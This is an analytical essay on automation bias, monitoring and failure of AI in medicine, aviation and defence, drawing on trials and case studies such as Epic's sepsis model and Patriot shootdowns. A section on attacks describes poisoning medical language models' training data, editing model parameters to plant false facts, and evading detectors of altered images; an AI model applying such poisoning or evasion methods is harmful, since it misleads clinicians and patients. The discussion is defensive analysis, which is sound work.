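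Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, while those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with faulty advice. These scores appear to average all six cases, so if the harm came only from the three faulty answers, the gap in those three cases was about twice as large.

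Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Training did not make them immune to wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group that worked without advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals partly fills that gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved with no advice.

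People may also fail to notice when human advice is wrong. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with an equally fallible model may therefore lose little, but other hospitals using that model may get the same wrong advice.

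### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The doctors in these experiments had minutes for each case. The crews who operated Patriot, the American missile system that defended coalition forces during the invasion of Iraq, had much less time. Patriot's software classified objects by fixed rules about their speed, height and path rather than by machine learning, but its crews were in much the same position as anyone who supervises a fast AI.

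On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the aircraft seemed to be flying straight at the battery. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not easily compare their picture of the airspace with anyone else's.

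Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, there would be about four false alarms and nine real ones, so about three alarms in ten would be wrong.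 A crew whose training had been full of real missiles would have had no reason to expect so many false alarms.

In March, the crew had a minute to respond to a wrong classification and no good way to check it, so it is a little unfair to describe the crews simply as too trusting. More scepticism would have helped only if the crew had also had another source to consult, and a crew that doubted every alarm might have let a real missile through.

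### How air traffic controllers learn where to trust a tool

Under better conditions, experts can learn to rely on a faulty tool safely. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and held discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers. The controllers use software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close together. One said that when an aircraft was due to climb, at least half the conflicts a tool warned about were never real, and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another said a tool's advice was right about 90% of the time, and described learning where to be careful after being caught out.

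Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours". A controller knows that the tool does well with some kinds of traffic and badly with others, and so doesn't trust or distrust it as a whole. Controllers work in regular teams, called watches, and pass on what they have learned. The researchers conclude that a tool need not be perfect to be useful, as long as people can recognise when it is unreliable.

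This is encouraging, but the controllers have an advantage over many users of AI because they see the tool's mistakes often and soon find out how each one turned out. If a controller sees 50 alerts a shift and one in ten is wrong, they will see five mistakes a shift and soon learn the pattern. With an error rate of one in 100,000, they would see a mistake about once in ten years. The more accurate tool is safer, but nobody will learn its weaknesses by using it.

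The study also describes what controllers do and say but does not count the errors they catch. Most of the examples are unnecessary warnings, which a controller can dismiss after looking at the radar. Noticing a conflict the tool failed to predict is much harder, as it was for the radiologists, and the interviews offer little evidence about that.

### Whether colonoscopists lost their skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software after the centres introduced it. The centres used the software only on some days, and the study compares colonoscopies done without it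 in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other explanations are harder to exclude because the study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. The centres carried out 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have hurried, and different patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting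 the bowel. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers this an important omission and adds that detection was low from the start, compared with an American target of 35%.

A less-noticed result points the same way. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% found before it was introduced, though this difference was not statistically significant. If detection was lower both with and without the AI, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

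Three months is a very short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use the short period to argue that their doctors' abilities would not have changed without the AI, but it is also evidence against deskilling. A change in attention seems more likely. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was running. Doctors who got used to the software's marks may have searched less actively on days without them. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change, so the missed growths were probably small.

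Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since run a better test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the AI, while the doctors used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

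| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their figure after they gave it up was still higher than their first, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each procedure. Neither group got significantly worse, though the result is less certain for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a modest loss of skill but not for one as large as in Poland. However, the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian doctors gave up the AI entirely, whereas the Polish doctors knew they would have it back within days.

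*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the best doctors kept improving. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers, and suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. For distraction to explain the difference in cancers, doctors with AI would have to have missed more than half of the cancers in front of them. The hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, so a difference between the two groups of patients seems at least as likely an explanation.

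The evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weaker now than it seemed in 2025. But these doctors kept practising, and most of the studies were short. Airline pilots have lived with automation for much longer. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many struggled to track the aircraft's position without a map display or to recognise that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of nurses, they will still be able to set up a pump by hand but lose their sense of what dose is reasonable. Ibrahim and colleagues think losing a narrow skill matters less when the tool is very reliable, as with calculators and mental arithmetic, but the dosing pump is not yet that reliable.

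### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it could have scored about 16 percentage points higher by copying its answers.

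The trial did not examine why the doctors gained so little. Perhaps they asked the model poor questions, or dismissed correct answers that clashed with their first impressions. Sánchez offers another explanation, also untested. A doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one, so a doctor who is less accurate than the model has no good way to tell which of its answers to accept.

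False alarms make the problem worse. In the outside test of Epic's sepsis warning model across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of the alerts were false, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A nurse who learned to ignore the alerts would usually be right but would occasionally leave a very sick patient untreated. Hospitals had used the model routinely without recognising how badly it performed. Even attentive staff need statistics to notice a bad model because, as Sánchez explains, they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how the model performs across thousands.

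Making people more suspicious of all AI advice is therefore a poor remedy, because the extra wrongful rejections can outnumber the extra errors caught. A useful remedy helps people tell good advice from bad, but few trials report both errors caught and good advice rejected.

### How well the remedies work

Requiring people to record their own answer before they see the AI's should help most with errors of omission, because they have to search the whole image unaided. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first also doesn't make people stick to their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who read mammograms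 before seeing the AI's assessment. Sometimes they changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but about as often they changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

Working out an answer before seeing the AI's also takes time. At three minutes per dose, the nurse with 1,152 proposals in a 12-hour shift would need almost 58 hours. In breast screening, a full unaided reading of every scan would use up some of the working time the AI is supposed to save. The method suits important decisions that don't come up often.

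According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Many explanations are approximations that a separate program computes after the model has given its answer. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Explanations work better when they make an error easy to spot, as Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 with people solving mazes. For example, if the explanation is "Dose based on a weight of 70 kilograms", a nurse treating a small child can see the error at once. If it is a paragraph on why the dose suits the patient's kidneys, the nurse would have to redo the reasoning to check it.

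In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing how likely each of the AI's outputs is to be right. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested something similar. It followed much the same plan as Qazi's trial, with 72 AI-trained doctors and advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

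That is roughly half the size of the damage in Qazi's trial, a worthwhile gain for a few extra queries to other models. The gain may be smaller in practice because the researchers planted the errors. Other models may spot a planted error more easily than one that a language model makes naturally, especially if they learned from similar data and make the same error. A green light on a wrong answer could then leave the doctor worse off than no light. The traffic light is in effect a guard that advises instead of blocking, and like any other guard, it can fail together with the AI.

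Even so, a warning can help by directing reviewers to outputs where errors are more common. Suppose the AI in the worked example marks 5% of its outputs as doubtful, and these contain 80% of its errors. In a million cases, the 50,000 marked outputs then contain 800 errors, or about one in 63. If the reviewer catches 90% of those errors and only 10% of the others, 260 errors get through instead of 500. But 180 of the 260 are in unmarked outputs, so reviewing the marked ones more carefully would not catch them.

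Planting errors among an AI's outputs, as airports plant images of weapons in X-rays, means reviewers see errors more often. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards, but that people who expect more targets raise more false alarms. Suppose a million outputs contain 1,000 real errors, and planted errors raise the share that a reviewer catches from 50% to 80% but cause one more wrongful rejection in every 1,000 correct outputs. The reviewer then catches 300 more errors and rejects about 1,000 more good outputs. That is probably a good exchange for a morphine pump, since a nurse can reconsider a rejected dose within minutes, but a bad one for a missile crew, where each wrongful rejection could let a real missile through. Planted errors also don't show whether reviewers would notice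 kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

Regular practice without the AI is meant to preserve skill, but it is still unclear how much it helps. The Polish doctors worked without the software on many days, and their unaided detection still fell. The harm to patients from such practice is easier to estimate. Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the AI raised the share of procedures that found a polyp from 31.9% to 39.5%, so working without it one day in ten would mean missing a polyp in about eight more patients per 1,000. A hospital could avoid this by having staff practise on recorded cases, where the answers are known and no patient is at risk.

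## Whether safety evidence still holds after deployment

Recorded cases are a fair test of staff only while new patients resemble the recorded ones. Similarly, most evidence about an AI component holds only while the system and its conditions resemble those that were tested. A certificate covers the version that the assessor examined, a trial covers the patients who enrolled, and a service record covers the roads where the cars drove. This evidence can stop applying when conditions change, when someone attacks the system, or when the supplier alters the software. If hundreds of operators use the same model, the evidence can stop applying to all of them at once.

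### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. The best-studied medical example is Epic's sepsis warning model. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic record systems, released the model in 2018. It scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

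In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) report the outside test mentioned earlier, which they ran at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model issued alerts in 18% of hospital stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the sepsis patients it caught, so at most one in 38 alerted patients could have benefited from the alert.

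The usual summary measure for such a model is the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, well below what the company had reported.

Part of that gap came from how Epic identified sepsis, not from a shift. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. Epic's evidence was therefore about a slightly different question from the one doctors cared about. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also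 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the rise came from healthier patients staying away, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations. But the number of alerts also rose 43%, from about 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. If the number had stayed the same, the share would have reached only 14%. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were right. Nurses at Michigan had complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

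### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it prospectively on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

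That is an improvement, but it still leaves staff with many false alarms. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For each case that began within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises ignoring the score in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the other 70% means catching about 42% of all cases.

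The right threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's setting would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and its staff would see only that there were few alerts. Even if a model has the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere, a larger share of its alerts are false where sepsis is rarer. At the Oregon site, where 6.4% of the visits studied involved sepsis, about one in four flagged patients had it. At a hospital where 1.8% of visits involve sepsis, about one in twelve would.

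Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning at three hospitals around Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when evaluated with one score per patient, but 0.62 when evaluated on its predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them. The hour-by-hour evaluation also found 24 false alerts for every true one. Using one score per patient gives a higher AUC partly because, for patients who developed sepsis, it ignores false alarms from earlier in their stay.

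Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts. Muting can have both effects, so a hospital that follows this advice should check whether its own mute suppresses true alarms.

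### What monitoring can detect

It can take weeks to find out whether a model's predictions came true, so most monitoring looks for early signs of trouble. Drift monitoring compares a recent batch of inputs or outputs with an older batch. Out-of-distribution detection examines one input at a time and flags any that look unlike the training data. If a ward with AI-controlled morphine pumps starts to admit children, a simple check on body weight will flag the first child. The same check will miss a patient with a rare combination of weight, age and kidney function if each value is ordinary on its own.

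Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried drift monitoring on a model that predicts death within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. One of the shifts they found came from a hospital changing the number of certain blood tests it ran. Shifts of this kind cut the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

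The monitor detected no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. When it used two-week windows, it detected a shift only in April 2020. A short window catches brief changes but contains fewer patients, which makes small changes harder to distinguish from chance.

An alarm also doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, and ran two monitors on the models that read them. The monitor that tracked a model's internal calculations raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, while the one that tracked its outputs did so for 52%. The researchers then changed the internal calculations in six ways that could not affect the outputs. The internal monitor flagged all six changes, and the output monitor flagged none.

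Badea and colleagues point out that a model's outputs can stay nearly stable while it gets worse for one group of patients, so hospitals should not monitor outputs alone. Because both of their X-ray models fell short of the study's standard for accuracy, the results are better evidence about monitoring methods than about products in clinical use.

Waiting for the true outcomes creates a different problem, because a useful warning changes them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors treat them and prevent 40 of them from deteriorating. The model will then appear to have been right about 10 patients instead of 50, and the hospital may withdraw it even though it worked. In simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points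 made the share of correct alerts look about 65% lower than it was.

For sepsis, the error can also go the other way and make alerts look more accurate than they are. Researchers usually identify a case partly by the doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct.

A hospital could avoid both problems by hiding the model's output for a random group of patients, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead correct the figures by estimating what would have happened without treatment. This worked well in their simulations, where they knew the answer. To use the method, a hospital would need a good estimate of how much the treatment helps, and would have to assume that no unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients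 has distorted that estimate.

Taking people out of the work also removes a check on the AI. When radiologists read every X-ray, a department can compare their reports with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that this is no longer possible if the AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample. They would have to read 30,000 X-rays without finding a miss to show that the AI's miss rate is below one in 10,000.

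Few hospitals do even simple monitoring of AI after deployment. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, most institutions relied on ad hoc methods, and one medical informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". A review, *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, cites a count showing that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI healthcare products came with a plan for surveillance after release. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, still found few reports of monitoring systems in everyday use.

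### What incident reports miss

Hospitals, manufacturers and patients can report failures to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked up 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports were about fewer than five devices, mainly a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The makers of those devices may simply be more conscientious about reporting.

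None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened, and about a third gave no date. Two were classed as deaths, but according to the text of both reports, the death was unrelated to the device. The reporting form covers malfunctions, injuries and deaths, which works for visible faults such as a cracked pump casing. If a model slowly becomes less accurate for elderly patients, a nurse would not notice a malfunction to report.

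Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, after a median of 458 days on the market. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no incident report in the American database, before or after the recall, and no safety notice in the databases of 18 European countries. They matched records by product name and may have missed some. Still, anyone relying on those databases alone would have seen no sign of trouble in about half of the recalled devices.

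### When someone attacks

Nobody intended the changes discussed so far to be harmful. An attacker, however, looks for the conditions in which a component fails and then creates them.

One method is to alter what the component perceives. In *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, the journalist Adam Green gives the example of a sticker on a stop sign, which a human driver would ignore but which can make a car's AI misread the sign. Another is to send a sensor false signals. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make a drone's receiver report the wrong position. The AI then controls the drone correctly but flies it to the wrong place, and a guard meant to keep the drone inside a block of airspace will let it leave if the guard uses the same receiver.

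Attackers can also interfere before the component exists, by planting false material in its training data. Language models are exposed to this attack, called data poisoning, because their developers collect text from the open internet. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated it on a widely used collection of training text. When they replaced just 0.001% of the text with medical misinformation, the resulting models became more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have had no warning.

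The team also tested a defence that checks a model's statements against a database of established medical relationships. This is a guard in the sense used earlier, and it is promising because it doesn't depend on the model. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, which means it missed about one harmful statement in twelve. Judging from the study's other accuracy figure, about one in five of the statements it flagged were harmless. That proportion would be much higher in ordinary use, where harmful statements should be rarer than in the test.

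Someone with access to a finished model can tamper with it directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters could insert chosen false facts while preserving its performance on other medical tasks. These studies show that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone has carried one out on a model in clinical use.

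### Why failure rates don't apply to an adversary

Suppose a car's AI misreads one road sign in 100,000 in tests that draw signs more or less at random. An attacker needs to find only one alteration that works, and can then leave it on a sign at a busy junction, where every car with that software will misread it. The test result then no longer predicts how often cars will misread signs, even though the AI is no worse than it was in the tests.

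Luca Arnaboldi, a security researcher at the University of Birmingham, told Green that nobody can calculate the probability that an attacker will put a rock on the road, but the danger is certain once the rock is there. Past attacks can be counted, as banks do with fraud, but a newly published method can immediately make the count useless. Green reports that cyberattacks on car and transport companies more than doubled in 2025.

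Calculations of how much a guard reduces risk also stop holding when there is an attacker, because someone who wants to cause harm will search for a situation that defeats both the AI and its guard, and will try again after each failure. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence of how its cars perform in ordinary traffic, but very little evidence of how they would perform against people seriously trying to make them crash.

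Deliberate attack matters most in defence. Most criminals who hack a hospital want money, which they would not get by subtly changing doses. A military enemy wants the system to fail, can spend years finding out how to make it fail, and may capture a working copy to practise on. It also has good reason to save its best method for war. A targeting model could therefore perform perfectly in 1,000 exercises and then fail in every unit when a war begins. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against an enemy's attempts to defeat the weapon, but testers can try only the methods they know or can invent.

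Detection helps against careless attackers. Out-of-distribution checks can flag a crudely altered image, and comparing the satellite position with the drone's own motion sensors can expose a sudden false jump. Skilled attackers also design their attacks to evade the detector. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, examined ten published methods for detecting altered images and bypassed all of them. An output check will also miss a poisoned fact that its database doesn't cover.

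### Why safety and security teams need one analysis

Safety engineers traditionally ask how often a hazard will arise by accident, while security engineers ask who might cause it on purpose. Many companies give the two jobs to separate teams. Arnaboldi calls this separation a mistake because the effect on the vehicle is the same whether the cause is accidental or deliberate.

The morphine pump shows how the safety and security teams can both miss a hazard. The safety team assumes that the weight on a patient's record is wrong once in 10,000 cases, because nurses occasionally mistype it, and accepts the risk. The security team finds that an intruder on the hospital network could edit patient records, and classes this as a threat to privacy. Both conclusions are reasonable, but neither team has listed the hazard that an intruder could add a zero to every weight on a ward and cause many overdoses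 in one night.

Safety and security teams can also work against each other. A password on the pump keeps intruders out, but it delays a nurse who has to stop the flow in an emergency. Security engineers want to repair a weakness the day they hear of it, while safety engineers want to test the repair for months because it changes an approved system. Someone who understands both the danger of an attack and the danger of an untested repair has to decide how long a known weakness may stay open.

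This question comes up often with cars. Green reports that researchers at a 2025 hacking contest found 49 previously unknown weaknesses in vehicle systems in three days. United Nations rules, mandatory for new vehicles in many countries since July 2024, require manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. The rules give the two teams a legal reason to talk, although a manufacturer could presumably comply with two separate sets of documents.

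### When the software changes

Updates to medical AI are common. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version. The FDA's predetermined change control plans cover changes the manufacturer describes in advance. Operators may still not know how an update affects their own arrangements.

The Michigan test of Epic's original model used an alert threshold of 6. For the new version, Epic suggested starting at 25, and at every hospital in the 2026 study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 or higher. A hospital that installed the new version but left the threshold at 6 would have sent its staff far too many alerts, even though the new model is better. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends that each update have a recorded version, a named person who approved it, an audit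 trail and a way to go back to the previous version.

None of this is possible if the operator doesn't know about the change. Many organisations use language models that run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change a model without changing its name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to work through the problem in steps when asked. Anyone who tested the model in March and used it in June would have been relying on evidence about a different system. Suppliers now often let customers choose a fixed version, but they usually withdraw old versions eventually.

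A system's behavior can also change without an update. Some AI agents store notes from one session and use them in later ones. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a mistake or a planted falsehood in those notes can become "silently authoritative". The model can then behave differently than it did in testing, even though its parameters and approved version number are unchanged.

Operators can detect some of these changes at little cost. If the model runs on the hospital's own computers, software can calculate a digital fingerprint of its files and compare it with that of the approved version, which reveals any alteration. If the model runs elsewhere, the hospital can send it the same 1,000 recorded cases every night and compare the answers. This will reveal a broad change by the next morning, though language models often vary their wording from run to run, so some differences do not indicate a change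 in the model. Like a maker's tests before release, this check will probably miss a very rare fault, and repeating the same cases each night does not make it more likely to find one.

Lipps and Sinthungu conclude in *On the Establishment of Trust* that a single certification at the start is inadequate for systems that suppliers update and retrain. The National Academies committee likewise expects that existing rules on changes will need to be extended to cover regular model updates and expected changes in the operating environment.

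### When many operators depend on one model

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using Epic's revised sepsis model, according to figures the company gave Wong and colleagues. Each hospital can tune the model, so the copies differ a little, but they share a design and a supplier.

Suppose 100 hospitals in a region each have a 1% chance per year of a dangerous fault in their dosing model, and the region can cope if up to five of them have to stop using their pumps. The expected number of hospitals affected is one a year, whether each has its own model or all share one. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from something they all share, such as a software library.

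| | Separate models | A tenth of the risk shared | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no faults | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance that six or more hospitals are affected in a year | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The shared model looks safer in almost every year. Over a decade, a hospital manager would probably see about ten faults with separate models and none with the shared one, and would conclude that sharing was better. But when the shared model does fail, no neighbouring hospital can take the patients. The table counts faults over a whole year, so if the region's limit applies at any one moment, separate models are safer than the table suggests. Their faults would usually fall in different weeks, while a shared fault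 can affect every hospital at once.

This has already happened with conventional software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but the machines had already crashed, and many needed repair by hand. Customers who had chosen to stay one version behind still received the update, because that setting did not cover this type of update.

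Buying from different suppliers helps less than it seems to, because two products may use the same underlying model and the buyer may have no way to find out. Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first should therefore measure how often both are wrong on the same case, using its own cases.

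Sharing a model does have advantages. One repair fixes it for everyone, and rare faults become easier to find. If a fatal error affects one patient in 20,000, a hospital that treats 2,000 patients a year will see it about once in ten years and will probably put it down to bad luck. A hundred such hospitals will see about ten cases a year, enough for an investigator to notice a pattern, provided that each hospital recognises that the pump may have been at fault, records which version was running, and sends the report to someone who compares it with the others.

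## What a workable balance requires in aviation, medicine and defence

The pattern behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes became clear only after the second, less than five months after the first. Both began with MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down after a false sensor reading. MCAS contained no machine learning, and its programmers could have explained every line of it. Boeing and the FAA went wrong by depending on a sensor, a hazard rating, the pilots' reactions and each other without checking that any of them was reliable. A team that deploys AI can easily make the same mistake.

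### What Boeing and the FAA took on trust

The 737 MAX carries two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the airflow, but MCAS relied on only one of them. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a system that used at least two sensors, had limited power to push the nose down, and could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail only once per activation. Pilots could also switch it off just by pulling back on the stick.

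Boeing first gave the airliner's MCAS little power too. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions rare on airline flights. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The company had rated an unwanted activation as "major" and kept that rating after pilots tried the new version in a simulator. FAA guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one.

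The rating depended on how pilots would react. The NTSB, the American board that investigates transport accidents, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing assumed crews would readily recognise the movement, act at once to counter it, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In the simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser but did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots never had to deal with the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that such a failure also triggers. The Lion Air crew faced all of these at once, while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

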